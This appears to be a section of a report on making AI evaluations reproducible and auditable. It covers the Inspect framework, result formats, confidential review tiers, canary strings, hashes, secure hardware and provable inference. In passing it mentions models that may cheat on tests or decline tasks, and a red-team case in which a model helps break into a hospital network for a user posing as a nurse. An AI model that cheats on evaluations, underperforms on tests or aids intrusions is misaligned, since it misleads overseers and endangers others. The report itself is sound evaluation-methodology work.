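Even a handful of transcripts is useful, because it shows what the instructions looked like, whether the tools worked at all, and how the grader treated an ordinary answer. Someone who picks odd-looking runs, such as very short successes, will find faults faster than the formula suggests. But they need at least a list of all the runs to pick from, and they can't use the result to estimate how common a fault is. Re-scoring the whole test requires every transcript, and so does searching for a fault that nobody knew about when the sample was drawn, as with the SWE-bench change histories.

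### Cost, confidentiality and dangerous content

Few evaluators have close to 481 million transcripts. One person could read the transcripts of all 68 of the invented developer's successes, at 10,000 words each, in a little over a week and find out whether the model had really broken into the computers. For larger sets, a first scan that takes little compute can filter out most transcripts. Anthropic's first scan passed only about 2% on to Claude.

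Personal data is often a smaller problem in tests than in ordinary chats, because the people and companies in a simulation are usually invented. But the runs that outsiders most want to see tend to be the ones that involve real people or companies. Anthropic withheld most of the incident transcripts to protect the organisations affected, but released the one from Mythos 5 and agreed to give METR wide access to the rest. Removing details from a transcript can also spoil it as evidence. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, a reader can't judge whether a model cheated without the full instructions it was given. For sensitive runs, showing the complete text to a few trusted outsiders is therefore better than publishing a heavily redacted version.

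Some companies will refuse to share transcripts that contain trade secrets or unpublished test questions. CAISI suggests that these companies release a representative subset or, failing that, the test settings and a description of how they checked the transcripts for cheating.

Transcripts of weapons or hacking tests may contain instructions that would help an attacker, so evaluators often can't publish them, but they can still publish counts. AISI kept its hacking tasks private and hid the models' names, but still reported that a model it called B4 did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. Because the names are hidden, outsiders can't tell which company made B4 or whether the refusals lowered any score that the company published.

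## Software, formats and public collections for reusable tests

Suppose a university asks the invented developer for its 200-task test, receives the files and can't get them to run. The harness tries to connect to the developer's own servers, the code calls the model by an internal name, and some of the simulated computers download a program that has changed since March. A good engineer could probably fix all this in a few weeks, but writing a new test might take the university no longer.

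A portable test avoids most of that work. It keeps the tasks separate from the harness and the model, so a newcomer can try another model by changing one line. The software around each task also has to stay the same, so testers usually put it in a *container*, a package that includes a program and the versions of everything it needs. Keeping the finished container is safer than keeping the recipe for making it, because a recipe that downloads the latest version of something may give a different result next year. The test also needs a version number, software that writes a log automatically, and a licence that lets other people use and change the files.

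### Inspect, from task to log

Inspect is a free framework for writing and running such tests. AISI develops it with Meridian Labs and first released it in May 2024. The package listing for AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), released in September, shows an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and pass on the code.

The documentation, UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, builds every test from three parts. A *dataset* lists the tasks and their correct answers, a *solver* gets an answer out of the model, and a *scorer* grades it. Apart from a few lines that load the software, the invented developer's test could look like this:

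```python
@task
def break_in():
    return Task(
        version="1.2.0",
        dataset=json_dataset("200_computers.json"),
        solver=react(prompt=INSTRUCTIONS, tools=[bash()], attempts=1),
        scorer=includes(),
        sandbox="docker",
        token_limit=500_000,
        time_limit=7200,
    )
```

The dataset file holds the 200 instructions and their secret strings. The solver, `react`, is a ready-made agent that lets the model run a command, read the result and try again until it submits an answer. Docker, a widely used container system, runs the simulated computers. The user names the model when starting the test, not in the file, so the university would only have to type a different name to test next year's model.

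Small choices in this file can change the result. The scorer `includes` passes any answer that contains the secret string. It would therefore accept a correct string followed by a full stop, which an exact-match grader would reject, but also a list of fifty guesses that included the right one. The documentation's hacking example allows three attempts instead of one. With three independent attempts, a model that always solves 40 of the 200 tasks and has a 50% chance per attempt on another 56 would average 89 successes, or 44.5%. A developer who copied the example without changing the number of attempts would probably get a result above its 40% limit instead of below it.

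Inspect writes a log of every run, which AISI's *inspect_ai.log* describes. The log includes the test version, the exact state of the code, the software package versions, the model's settings and the limits. It also records whether the code contained changes not yet saved to the project's history. For each task it includes the messages, the tool calls, the score and any limit that stopped the run, so the university could, without reading a transcript, find the developer's 31 runs that ran out of tokens. The log doesn't include the head of security's reasons for choosing 40%.

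Re-scoring a test requires only its log. AISI's *Scoring Workflow* describes a command that applies the original scorer, or a new one, to the saved answers. By default, it keeps the old scores next to the new ones. People can also correct individual scores by hand, and Inspect keeps the old value, the editor's name and the reason for the change.

AISI's *Log Files* describes this history as an audit trail, but it is reliable only if the people who can edit the file are honest. The re-scoring command has an option that deletes the old scores, and anyone who can write to the file can change it in other ways. An auditor should therefore ask for a copy made on the day of the test.

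Another command turns a log into a settings file that Inspect can use to run the test again. With that file, the university has much less to guess about prompts and limits, but it still needs the task files, the containers and access to the same snapshot.

Other organisations have built on these formats. Transluce's *Inspect* guide explains how to load Inspect logs into Docent, its software for studying transcripts. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, uses Inspect so that other researchers can add their own tasks and scorers. Drupal, an open-source project for building websites, has proposed a structure for its own AI tests that matches Inspect's.

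### The public collection and its checks

AISI also runs Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests written for Inspect. It created the collection with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. The collection had more than 70 tests in mid-2025, and Inspect's documentation now lists over 200.

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how the repository's maintainers checked contributions. Many contributors were volunteers, who spent five weeks turning a published test into working Inspect code. They first wrote a plan, which a manager and another volunteer reviewed. Automatic checks then ran on the code, and people read logs to make sure that a strong model or a human could complete the tasks. The volunteers then ran leading models on at least part of the test and compared the scores with the published ones. If a score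 differed by more than 5%, somebody had to find out why. Such differences were fairly common because authors had not published details such as the temperature setting.

The last check was fairly weak because, to save money, contributors often ran only a random 10–20% of a test, or as much as $100 would buy. Suppose a volunteer copied the invented developer's test perfectly and ran 40 of its 200 tasks. If the 5% tolerance means five percentage points, the score would fall outside it nearly half the time by chance. A faulty copy could also pass. Reading the logs was probably the better safeguard.

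According to AISI's *Technical Contribution Guide*, the collection no longer accepts code for new tests. Authors instead keep the code themselves and add an entry to a register. The maintainers still accept repairs to tests already in the collection. An AI model reviews these repairs before a person does. Contributors should raise a test's version number whenever a change could affect its results.

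AISI's *Evaluation Checklist* shows that the old rules also required a new test to have a report on whether it measured what its name suggested and an analysis of transcripts from each model. The checklist's code standards are now optional. Someone who picks a test from the register should therefore ask its author for that report and analysis, or read some transcripts, before relying on the score.

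### What the alternatives standardise

The other two widely used harnesses come from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and from Stanford University, whose harness is called HELM. They save results in formats that are incompatible with each other and with Inspect's. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for results, with programs that convert the output of all three harnesses to it.

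| Tool | What it standardises | What it saves |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | How to write and run a test, including tests of agents | One log per test run, with settings, scores and full transcripts |
| EleutherAI's harness | How to put questions to a model and calculate the scores | Settings and scores; individual answers only if the user turns this on |
| HELM | Test scenarios, prompts and measures | Several files per run, with prompts, answers and a score for each question |
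| Every Eval Ever | How to report a result from any source | Who ran the test, the model, the settings and the scores; individual answers are optional |

Every Eval Ever helps people compare results from many places after tests have been run. It doesn't run tests itself, so it can't replace a harness. By May 2026 its public database held more than 200,000 results in 31 original formats, covering 22,235 models. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating these runs with a mid-priced model would cost about $221,000. The estimate assumes answers of only 20 tokens and leaves out the much higher cost of testing agents.

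Nobody may change a record once the database has accepted it. Contributors correct a mistake by adding a new record that points to the old one. When two people submit different scores for the same model, the database keeps both.

A common format can't supply information that nobody recorded. About 71% of the results in Every Eval Ever came through alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, and papers seldom include every setting. For 98% of its results, the database doesn't show which service ran the model. OpenEval, another public collection, focuses on individual questions and has more than 8 million answers from 64 tests. It is more useful for re-scoring a test or looking for broken questions, but it covers far fewer tests than Every Eval Ever, which has 2,273.

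### The same test with different scores

Two pieces of software can give very different scores for what looks like the same test. These examples all come from Batzner and colleagues:

| Test and model | First score | Second score | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, LLaMA 65B | 63.7 with HELM | 48.8 with EleutherAI's harness | The harness |
| WikiText perplexity, Llama 2 7B | 5.47 | 8.79 | Whether the software divided by tokens or by words |
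| CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8% with Claude Code | 42.2% with CORE-Agent | The agent software around the model |
| CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Opus 4.1 | 42.2% with Claude Code | 51.1% with CORE-Agent | The agent software around the model |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On such tests, EleutherAI's harness can count the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer, while HELM compares the text the model writes with the correct answer. Both methods are reasonable, but their scores aren't comparable.

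*Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The software adds up the model's prediction error over the whole text, *L*, divides it by the length, *N*, and calculates

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L/N}$$

Perplexity can be calculated per token or per word. Llama 2 splits the text into about 1.28 tokens per word, so the same predictions give a perplexity of 5.47 per token or 8.79 per word. The choice also affects comparisons between models. Llama 2's perplexity is half that of an older model, OPT-6.7B, when measured per token, but only 28% lower when measured per word, because OPT splits text differently.

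On CORE-Bench, the newer Opus 4.5 scores lower than Opus 4.1 with CORE-Agent but much higher with Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent. Kirgis and colleagues list evidence that developers' training can make models do worse in open-source harnesses, presumably because the models get used to the developer's own tools. A test of dangerous abilities that uses only a neutral shared harness could therefore underestimate what the model can do in the product people buy. Inspect can run Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI as agents, so an outsider can test a model in both a shared harness and the developer's own.

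Developers' published tests also circulate in slightly altered versions. OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. An introductory example in Inspect's documentation is named `simpleqa` but loads a dataset called SimpleQA-Verified. If someone reported the result as a SimpleQA score, readers would be unsure which questions the model had answered. They could find out from the log, which includes the dataset's name and location.

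Even the same harness can give different results a few years later. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 HELM tests on three older models and compared their results with the official ones, question by question. In one test, which asks whether two product listings describe the same item, the official and new runs each had 1,000 questions with matching identification numbers, but they had no questions in common. HELM picks its questions with a fixed random seed so that the selection stays the same. But a newer version of pandas, a common data-handling library, put the rows in a different order, so the same seed picked different pairs. A container with the old version would have prevented this. Batzner and colleagues noticed the mismatch because their format identifies each question by its content as well as its number.

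On a reasoning test run with the HELM software, the official answers from a model called Pythia were all empty and scored zero. The model had begun each answer with a line break, which HELM treated as the signal to stop. When Batzner and colleagues ran the same model with different software, it gave real answers and got some right. They had to find the cause in HELM's more detailed files, because the common format showed only that the answers were empty.

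### Turning each failure into a permanent test

When software engineers fix a bug, they often add a test that would have caught it and run that test on every later version. They call this a *regression test* because it shows whether the bug has returned.

This works well for the code around an AI test. If the invented developer's grader once rejected a correct answer because of a full stop, the developer can save that answer and check that every new version of the grader accepts it. In its guide, AISI tells contributors to replace the model with a stand-in that gives fixed answers, so that such checks come out the same way each time. These checks take seconds to run and need no access to an AI model.

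Regression tests for the model itself are harder. Suppose a red-teamer finds that the invented model will explain how to break into a hospital's network if the user claims to be a nurse who can't log in. The developer trains the model to refuse and keeps the conversation as a test. If the fault later returns in 5% of runs, the developer would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Testing for a hundred old failures this way would take 5,900 runs for each new version. That is practical for short conversations, but for hacking tasks that take two hours each, the developer would have to test for only the most serious failures.

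The model might also learn to refuse the nurse but still help a user who claims to be a technician, so the developer should write several variations and keep some out of training. A broader set of prompts helps for the same reason. SecureBio's screening benchmark covered a whole kind of request that earlier models had sometimes refused, which is why it detected the early GPT-6.2 Astra variant that rarely refused.

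*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes turning complaints from the public into repeatable tests. A city that uses AI in planning would record the change each complaint led to and keep a test that anyone could repeat on later versions of the system. Community representatives could ask the city to pause a feature, and people whose tests kept finding problems could be paid. Mushkani based the proposal on documents from four urban projects and has not yet tried it in a working system. The proposal addresses a weakness of regression tests in companies, where the person who can ignore a failed test is often the one who wants to release the product.

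### Shared errors and early standards

Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection could spread its mistakes to everyone who uses it, and that a push for standards could discourage better methods. Inspect has had faults that could spread this way. The UK AI Security Institute's list of fixes for Inspect includes one for agents' commands bypassing the transcript and another for a function that left out some tasks when it read a log. Anyone who used the affected versions could have had gaps in their records without knowing it.

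Default settings can distort test results as much as bugs can. When an Inspect test uses a model as its grader, the model under test grades its own answers unless the user names another grader. Two models compared under this default therefore have different graders, and the model that grades more leniently may get the higher score.

Shared tools probably prevent more errors than they spread, provided that people keep their logs. Private software has bugs too, and fewer people can notice them. When somebody finds a bug in Inspect, AISI can fix it for everyone, and the version numbers in old logs show which results it may have affected. But a developer and an outside evaluator who use the same scorer also share its errors, so for a decision about biological weapons, it would be worth paying somebody to rebuild the test with different software.

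Early standards are a bigger worry for methods than for file formats. Inspect Evals runs models without special prompts or other elicitation, because Abbas and colleagues wanted consistent comparisons. That is sensible for ranking models, but it is a poor standard for tests of dangerous abilities, which should measure what a model can do for someone who tries hard to get results from it.

The first versions of the Every Eval Ever format assume that each result belongs to a single model. A reviewer quoted in the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* asked what would happen when several models share the work. The reply was that a later, more modular version would support this. In the meantime, contributors can put extra details in a free-form field. Old records remain valid when the format changes.

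Developers could therefore agree on a log format now and leave prompts, limits and harnesses open. Even a limit on the number of messages can favour one model over another. AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* warns that some models announce a plan in one turn and carry it out in the next, so they need more turns for the same work. It advises test writers to have a capable model attempt the task and see how many turns it takes. They should try this with models from more than one company, or the limit will be suited to how the chosen model works.

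## Tests that cannot be published

Each of the hypothetical developer's 200 simulated computers contains a security flaw, a secret string and some software that the company wrote for its own use. Publishing them could teach hackers new techniques, let the next model learn the answers in training, and show competitors how the company builds its tools. These risks involve different people, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another, so the developer should consider each risk separately before withholding the whole suite.

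| Reason for secrecy | Who must not get the test | When the reason lapses | What usually helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would help someone do harm | Criminals, and anyone who might let it slip to them | For a software flaw, once everyone has fixed it; for a weapon, perhaps never | Review by a few vetted experts |
| Models could train on it | AI developers, sometimes including the one under test | When the test goes out of use | An outsider holds all or part of the test |
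| It reveals trade secrets | Competitors | As the product ages | A confidentiality agreement |

A confidentiality agreement protects trade secrets fairly well, because a company can sue over a breach and recover money. No lawsuit can recall weapons instructions that have leaked. If the worry is training, the safest course is not to give the developer the answers at all. (That is impossible when the developer wrote the test. It can only keep the file away from the staff who assemble training data.)

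Sorting the material by the reason for withholding it also reduces how much has to be withheld. The hypothetical developer could publish its settings, its scoring rule and its 200 passes and failures without causing any of these problems. An auditor who had signed an agreement could read the harness, and only the flaws and the strings would need stricter protection.

### Public, controlled and restricted evidence

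Vishwarupe and colleagues designed their three tiers for conference papers, but a developer writing a system card can ask the same questions. Would publishing the material create a serious risk? If so, could a qualified panel review it in confidence?

| Tier | When it applies | What the developer provides | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication would not materially raise misuse, security, privacy or legal risks | Prompts, code, scoring rules, data or a substitute for it, the model version, and instructions for a rerun | As much as any ordinary experiment |
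| Controlled | Publication is too risky, but confidential review is feasible | Private access for a panel or approved auditors, plus a public summary that justifies the redactions | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | A public statement of the claim and the reasons for secrecy | Background only; it cannot justify a release or show that a model is below a danger threshold |

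A developer can therefore keep a test entirely secret, but it then loses the right to cite the result as a reason for release.

The paper describes a made-up biological and chemical weapons test with 2,400 prompts, which its creators place in the controlled tier. A panel receives the prompts, the grader's instructions, the reasoning behind the danger threshold and the score for every prompt. It then publishes a short statement that the evidence adequately supports the claim, with three caveats: the model had no agent tools, nobody checked whether it recognised the test, and the AI grader disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample.

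On the full test, 8% would be 192 prompts. That would hardly matter if the model scored far below the threshold, but it could determine whether the model crossed the threshold if the score was close. The example's public summary gives no score, so a reader cannot tell how close the model was. A developer could add the score and the threshold without helping anyone build a weapon.

Vishwarupe and colleagues give "live" tests of how much a model helps with weapons as an example of the restricted tier. Applied literally, this would stop a developer from citing what may be its most realistic weapons test. But the developer's own staff have evidently found a safe way to handle the test, so a government laboratory with vetted scientists probably could too. A developer that says this is "not feasible" should have to argue why.

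A refusal test mostly belongs in the public tier. Vishwarupe and colleagues complain that developers often withhold the prompts and graders' instructions for tests such as HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Developers have little excuse for this, because a request for bomb-making instructions does not explain how to make a bomb. The harmful information is in the answers, which developers can withhold while publishing the prompts and grades. Jailbreaks that still work are an exception and should stay in the controlled tier until the developer has blocked them.

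If a test's prompts are public, a developer could train its model to refuse those exact requests and score 100%, and every outsider who reran the test would confirm the score. The three tiers don't account for this contamination, because they sort tests by the damage that publication would do. A refusal test therefore needs some unpublished prompts too, with a separate score for each set.

### Bringing the reviewer to the test

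The simplest way to show someone a secret test is to bring them to the developer's premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material to only part of an audit team, on site and under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement. At the invented developer, an auditor might use a computer with no internet connection to read the 200 tasks, pick 20 and watch the model attempt them. The auditor would leave with the results and notes that the company had checked for secrets.

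That check is the weak point, because a company that can delete a trade secret from the notes can also delete an embarrassing result. Both sides should agree beforehand on what the company may remove, and the auditor should be free to state publicly that it removed something. Illinois lets developers place limits on auditors, and evaluators' contracts often add others. Restrictions can also make a review so slow that nobody finishes it. The Study 329 team was slowed by a remote desktop that showed one page at a time.

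Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive for an auditor to see. A model could count how many of the 200 transcripts contain a particular hacking technique without revealing the technique. The auditor would have to trust the model, and trust that the developer had given it every transcript.

### Leaving a copy with someone else

With on-site review, the developer still holds the only copy. On the day of the release decision, it could deposit a second copy with an organisation that both sides trust, under terms that state who may open it and when. The developer then cannot lose the file or change it unnoticed.

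For controlled review, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a network of hosts that includes national AI safety institutes, METR and university laboratories. A weapons test would go to an institute with chemists and biologists, and a hacking test to METR or a similar evaluator. The conference would choose the host so that nobody could pick the most lenient one. Reviewers could not make local copies, and the host would log their access. Anyone who had published with the submitting researchers in the past five years could not review their work.

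They estimate 40 to 60 hours of panel time per paper. If 30 tests in a system card each needed a separate review, the work would take 1,200 to 1,800 hours, or most of a year for one person. Developers would have to choose the few tests that mattered most to the decision.

The proposed agreements would end when the conference published or rejected the paper. Someone investigating an accident later would need a holder that keeps files for years. The deposit probably still would not include the model, which is the developer's most valuable trade secret. The holder could re-score the transcripts and reuse the tasks on other models, but would need the developer's help to re-run the original test.

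### Withheld questions

Epoch AI planned to give OpenAI the questions but not the solutions for a holdout set of 50 FrontierMath problems. This set can show whether a model was trained on the answers to the other problems. Hiding the questions as well would be difficult, because anyone who tests a model on a company's servers sends the questions to that company.

A set of 50 can expose only fairly blatant contamination. Suppose a model could honestly solve 15% of the problems, but training on the other 250 has raised its score on those to 25%. The standard error of the gap between the two groups is

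$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{250} + \frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{50}} \approx 0.057$$

so the gap would have to exceed about 11 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The expected gap is only 10 points, and Epoch would miss the contamination more often than not. If training had raised the score on the 250 problems to 50%, the gap would be obvious. Both calculations assume that the withheld problems are as hard as the others.

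Withheld answers can also leak through the scores. Suppose a developer can submit answers to a hidden test of 50 yes-or-no questions as often as it likes and see its total score each time. By changing one answer at a time, it can work out the whole answer key in about 50 submissions. The holder should therefore limit how often anyone can submit.

### Marker strings

A marker string, or *canary string*, is a long random sequence that a test's makers put in every copy of the test. According to the LessWrong post *reasons to care about canary strings*, researchers introduced the idea in 2022 with BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. If a model can recite the string, its training data must have included some of those documents. A string of 32 hexadecimal digits has about $3 \times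 10^{38}$ possible values, so a model will not guess it by chance.

GPT-4, two older Claude models, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 have reproduced marker strings. This doesn't prove that any of them were trained on the tests, because people also put the strings in blog posts about AI evaluation. Many later tests built their own strings around the BIG-bench one, so if a model reproduces only the shared part, it's impossible to tell from that which test's string was in its training data.

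Google chooses to search for the text of test questions rather than filter by marker string. The post calls this the weaker method. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini called it stronger, because it also catches copies that have lost the string, but would prefer to use both. Using both would be best for private tests in particular, because their owners can give Google the marker string without sharing the questions, which Google would need for a text search.

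A developer could put a different string in each copy of a test it gives out. If a later model reproduces one of these strings, the developer will know which copy leaked. If no model reproduces any of them, that is weak evidence that nothing leaked, because models don't memorise everything in their training data.

### What a published hash proves

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a standard program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 hexadecimal digits. A tiny change to the file gives a completely different result:

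| Text | First 16 digits of its SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | d7a8fbb307d78094 |
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog. | ef537f25c895bfa7 |

Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from a hash to the file, or to make two different files with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a secret file without revealing its contents.

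The invented developer's head of security set the 40% limit on 1 March, and the test ran on 13 March. An outsider has only the company's word that the limit came first. Suppose that on 1 March the company had put the 200 tasks, the scoring rule and the limit in one file and published the file's hash somewhere the company could not later edit it. A year later, an auditor could hash the file and compare the result with the published hash. If all 64 digits matched, the limit must have existed before the test. GSK could have settled the dispute over its analysis plan for Study 329 in the same way.

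If the company had hashed only the limit, anyone could have hashed every whole number from 0 to 100 and seen which one matched. Adding a long random number to the file prevents this guessing, and the company reveals that number to the auditor along with the rest of the file.

A matching hash shows only that the file has not changed. The company might have run a different test, or run this one five times and reported the lowest score. It might also have published three hashes on 1 March, for files with limits of 30%, 40% and 50%, and later revealed only the file that suited it. A public register with one numbered entry per test would make this easy to spot. If somebody loses the file, outsiders have nothing to check against the hash.

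A hash also doesn't show that the test was any good. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes results on a private test as "information-free in a vacuum". A score of 34% on unknown tasks could mean almost anything. But if next year's model scores 60% and the published hash is the same, outsiders at least know that the company did not make the test easier.

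### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed, encrypted area that even the computer's owner cannot look into. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this to test a model without showing the model to the auditor or the test to the developer:

1. The sealed area starts up and sends out a signed statement of which software it is running.
2. The developer and the auditor check the statement. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor the encrypted test.
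3. The software runs the test and releases one overall result.
4. The hardware signs a record that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data, and the software publishes the record in a public log.
5. Customers who later use the model inside similar hardware can check that its hash is the one in the log.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares an ordinary processor with a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with secure areas to reduce the overhead to about five times.

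The prototype's slowness and the compression of the model could both change the result of a test. The prototype produced 1.84 tokens a second, so the invented developer's two-hour limit would stop each run after about 13,000 tokens, although the budget allows 500,000. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the full model scored 58.9%. In a test of dangerous abilities, both effects would make the model look safer than it is.

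Everyone also has to trust the company that makes the hardware, and Schnabl and colleagues cite several known kinds of attack. Running the test on two makers' hardware makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely, because an attacker has to break only one to get the secrets. Because only the overall result comes out, nobody can read the transcripts to see whether the model cheated or the tasks were broken.

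### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* uses mathematics in place of trusted hardware. The developer publishes a fingerprint of its model. When the model answers a question, the developer's software also produces a proof that a model with that fingerprint gives that answer. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model. The software turns the calculation into equations, arranged so that a few random checks will almost certainly reveal a false step anywhere. South and colleagues explain that, with an additional proof, a developer could show only the final score and keep the questions and answers private as well.

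The calculations used to be too slow to be practical. In 2024 South and colleagues needed about 46 minutes (2,781 seconds) for one proof on a language model with only 250,000 parameters, and each token required its own proof. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters would take about 18 days.

Two prototypes from November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which lets a provider prove which model wrote a response. Pogorelec (2026) reports its measured overhead in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Solberg (2026) presents the other prototype in *Sable*.

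| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Overhead compared with running the model | About 72 times per GPU, or 94 times under the heaviest load | 41 to 50 times |
| Speed | About 110 tokens a second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Size of one proof | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it | About 17 seconds | About 19 seconds |
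| Does it hide the model? | Yes | No; about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights |

By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token of the answer, which is enough for a multiple-choice test where the answer is a single letter. For 1,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each, generating the proofs would take about 2.6 hours on one GPU. The proofs would fill 19 GB, and an auditor could check them in just under five hours. A developer could produce such proofs today for a multiple-choice virology test.

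It could not do so for the 200-task hacking test, where one run can use 500,000 tokens. Solberg measured Sable on texts of up to 16,384 tokens and gives the length for FlashProve as 1,024. The simulated computers are another problem. South and colleagues point out that for a programming test, the proof would also have to cover running the code.

Both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with an exact whole-number version, which behaves slightly differently. Sable's version picks a different most likely next token from the original at 13.7% of positions, and FlashProve's does so at 6.8% or 9.4%, depending on the text. A developer would have to sell the version it had tested, or show that the difference did not matter. Anthropic does not promise that FlashProve's code matches the design it has formally proved correct.

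*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster check that samples part of the calculation and takes milliseconds. A full proof for Llama-2-7B took 388 seconds with an older system. But sampling gives weaker assurance, and the developer has to reveal some of the model's weights.

Unlike secure hardware, these proofs do not hide an outsider's test from the developer, because the developer has to run the model on the questions. They are most useful for showing that the tested model is the one on sale. If OpenAI had published a fingerprint of the tested model with o3's December 2024 score, and provided proofs for the version it released in April 2025, customers could have checked for themselves that the models were different. No proof can show that a test included the right questions or that the developer tried hard to draw out the model's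 abilities. For most release decisions, a competent auditor in a locked room is still cheaper and can check more.

### Who controls a private test

When a test is secret, its owner decides who can look for mistakes in it. Epoch could test any company's model on the FrontierMath problems that OpenAI owned and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers. A mathematician who wanted to check the answer key would therefore have needed the consent of a company whose own scores depended on it. Epoch later had to address errors in 42% of the test's problems.

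Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024, but received permission only ahead of the o3 announcement in December. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about the arrangement. Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open with them.

In a statement quoted in the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Outsiders cannot check a verbal agreement, and a company could keep this one and still raise its score by using the problems to choose between two model snapshots or to improve a prompt. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but its competitors could not have done it because they did not have the solutions.

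OpenAI funded the test, but Epoch still published a score for o3 well below the one OpenAI had announced. Somebody has to pay for several hundred very hard problems, and Epoch says it approached several potential funders before it partnered with OpenAI. A better contract would have let Epoch own the test, put the limits on OpenAI's use in writing, and made the terms public from the start. OpenAI could still have had a sample of the problems for its own work.

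### Too much secrecy and too many copies

Developers have good reasons to keep some tests secret, but they also benefit from secrecy when a test is bad, because a reader cannot tell whether a redacted page contained a dangerous protocol or a careless one. Much of what developers leave out is harmless, such as the number of attempts or the temperature setting. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose letting the review panel move material to a more public tier if it is not really sensitive, but this would help only with tests that somebody submits to a panel. Developers could do more on their own by giving a reason for each thing they withhold and a date for reconsidering it. For example, people could hold a company to the statement "Trade secret, until we retire this model."

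A test shared only with approved reviewers may still leak. Suppose each reviewer of a weapons test has a 1% chance of letting it leak, through carelessness or a stolen laptop. The chance of at least one leak is then about 7% with a panel of seven, and about 50% if ten different panels of seven see the test over the years. The 1% is a guess, but the chance of a leak rises with every new person, so there is good reason to have the same few people review such a test each time.

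Vishwarupe and colleagues also warn that qualified reviewers are scarce and that some have ties to the companies they would review. A company could more easily win reviewers over if the same few people were used every time. Despite that risk, a small group is justified for a weapons test, because a leak could do permanent damage, provided that its members have no financial ties to the developer and serve fixed terms. If a test is secret only to keep it out of training data, the developer can let many more people see it, because leaked questions can be replaced with new ones.

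## How long a kept test remains usable

Suppose an auditor asks the invented developer to repeat its 200-task test two years later. The company still has all the files, but it has retired the model, the simulated computers need software that no longer installs, and the engineer who built them has left. Keeping the files took only disk space, but to keep the test runnable the company would also have needed a working model and grader, the old software, and somebody who knew how it all fitted together.

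A test that still runs can stop being informative, for example if newer models were trained on its answers or can solve nearly every task.

### How a test stops running

The model is often the first part of a kept test to become unavailable. Going by the dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired Claude Opus 4 after about 13 months and Claude Sonnet 4.5 after about 14. Requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access for "ongoing and comparative studies", and gives at least 60 days' notice. That is enough time to run almost any test, but it may not be enough to notice that a test needs running, find the money and write the missing code.

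OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before shutting down its main models, but sometimes as little as two weeks for previews. It will shut down o3 and GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. After that, outsiders cannot repeat Epoch's check of o3 unless OpenAI sells them dedicated capacity, which it does in some cases.

The model behind a name can also change. A dated name such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` identifies one snapshot, but a name ending in "latest" is meant to point to newer versions as they are released. If the record contains only a "latest" name, nobody can tell later which version the developer tested.

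Providers also remove settings that old tests use. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs use its models, rejects any request that sets the temperature. Older versions still accept the setting, but for Claude 4.7 and later they allow only the default value. A script from 2025 that sets the temperature to 0 will fail on a current model. Deleting that line lets the script run again, but at a different temperature from the one that produced the old score.

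A test that uses an AI model as grader depends on that model as well as the one being tested. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, and any test that relies on one of them for grading will then need a new grader, even if the model being tested is still available. OpenAI is also closing its platform for running evaluations, which included graders, and has told users to move to another tool.

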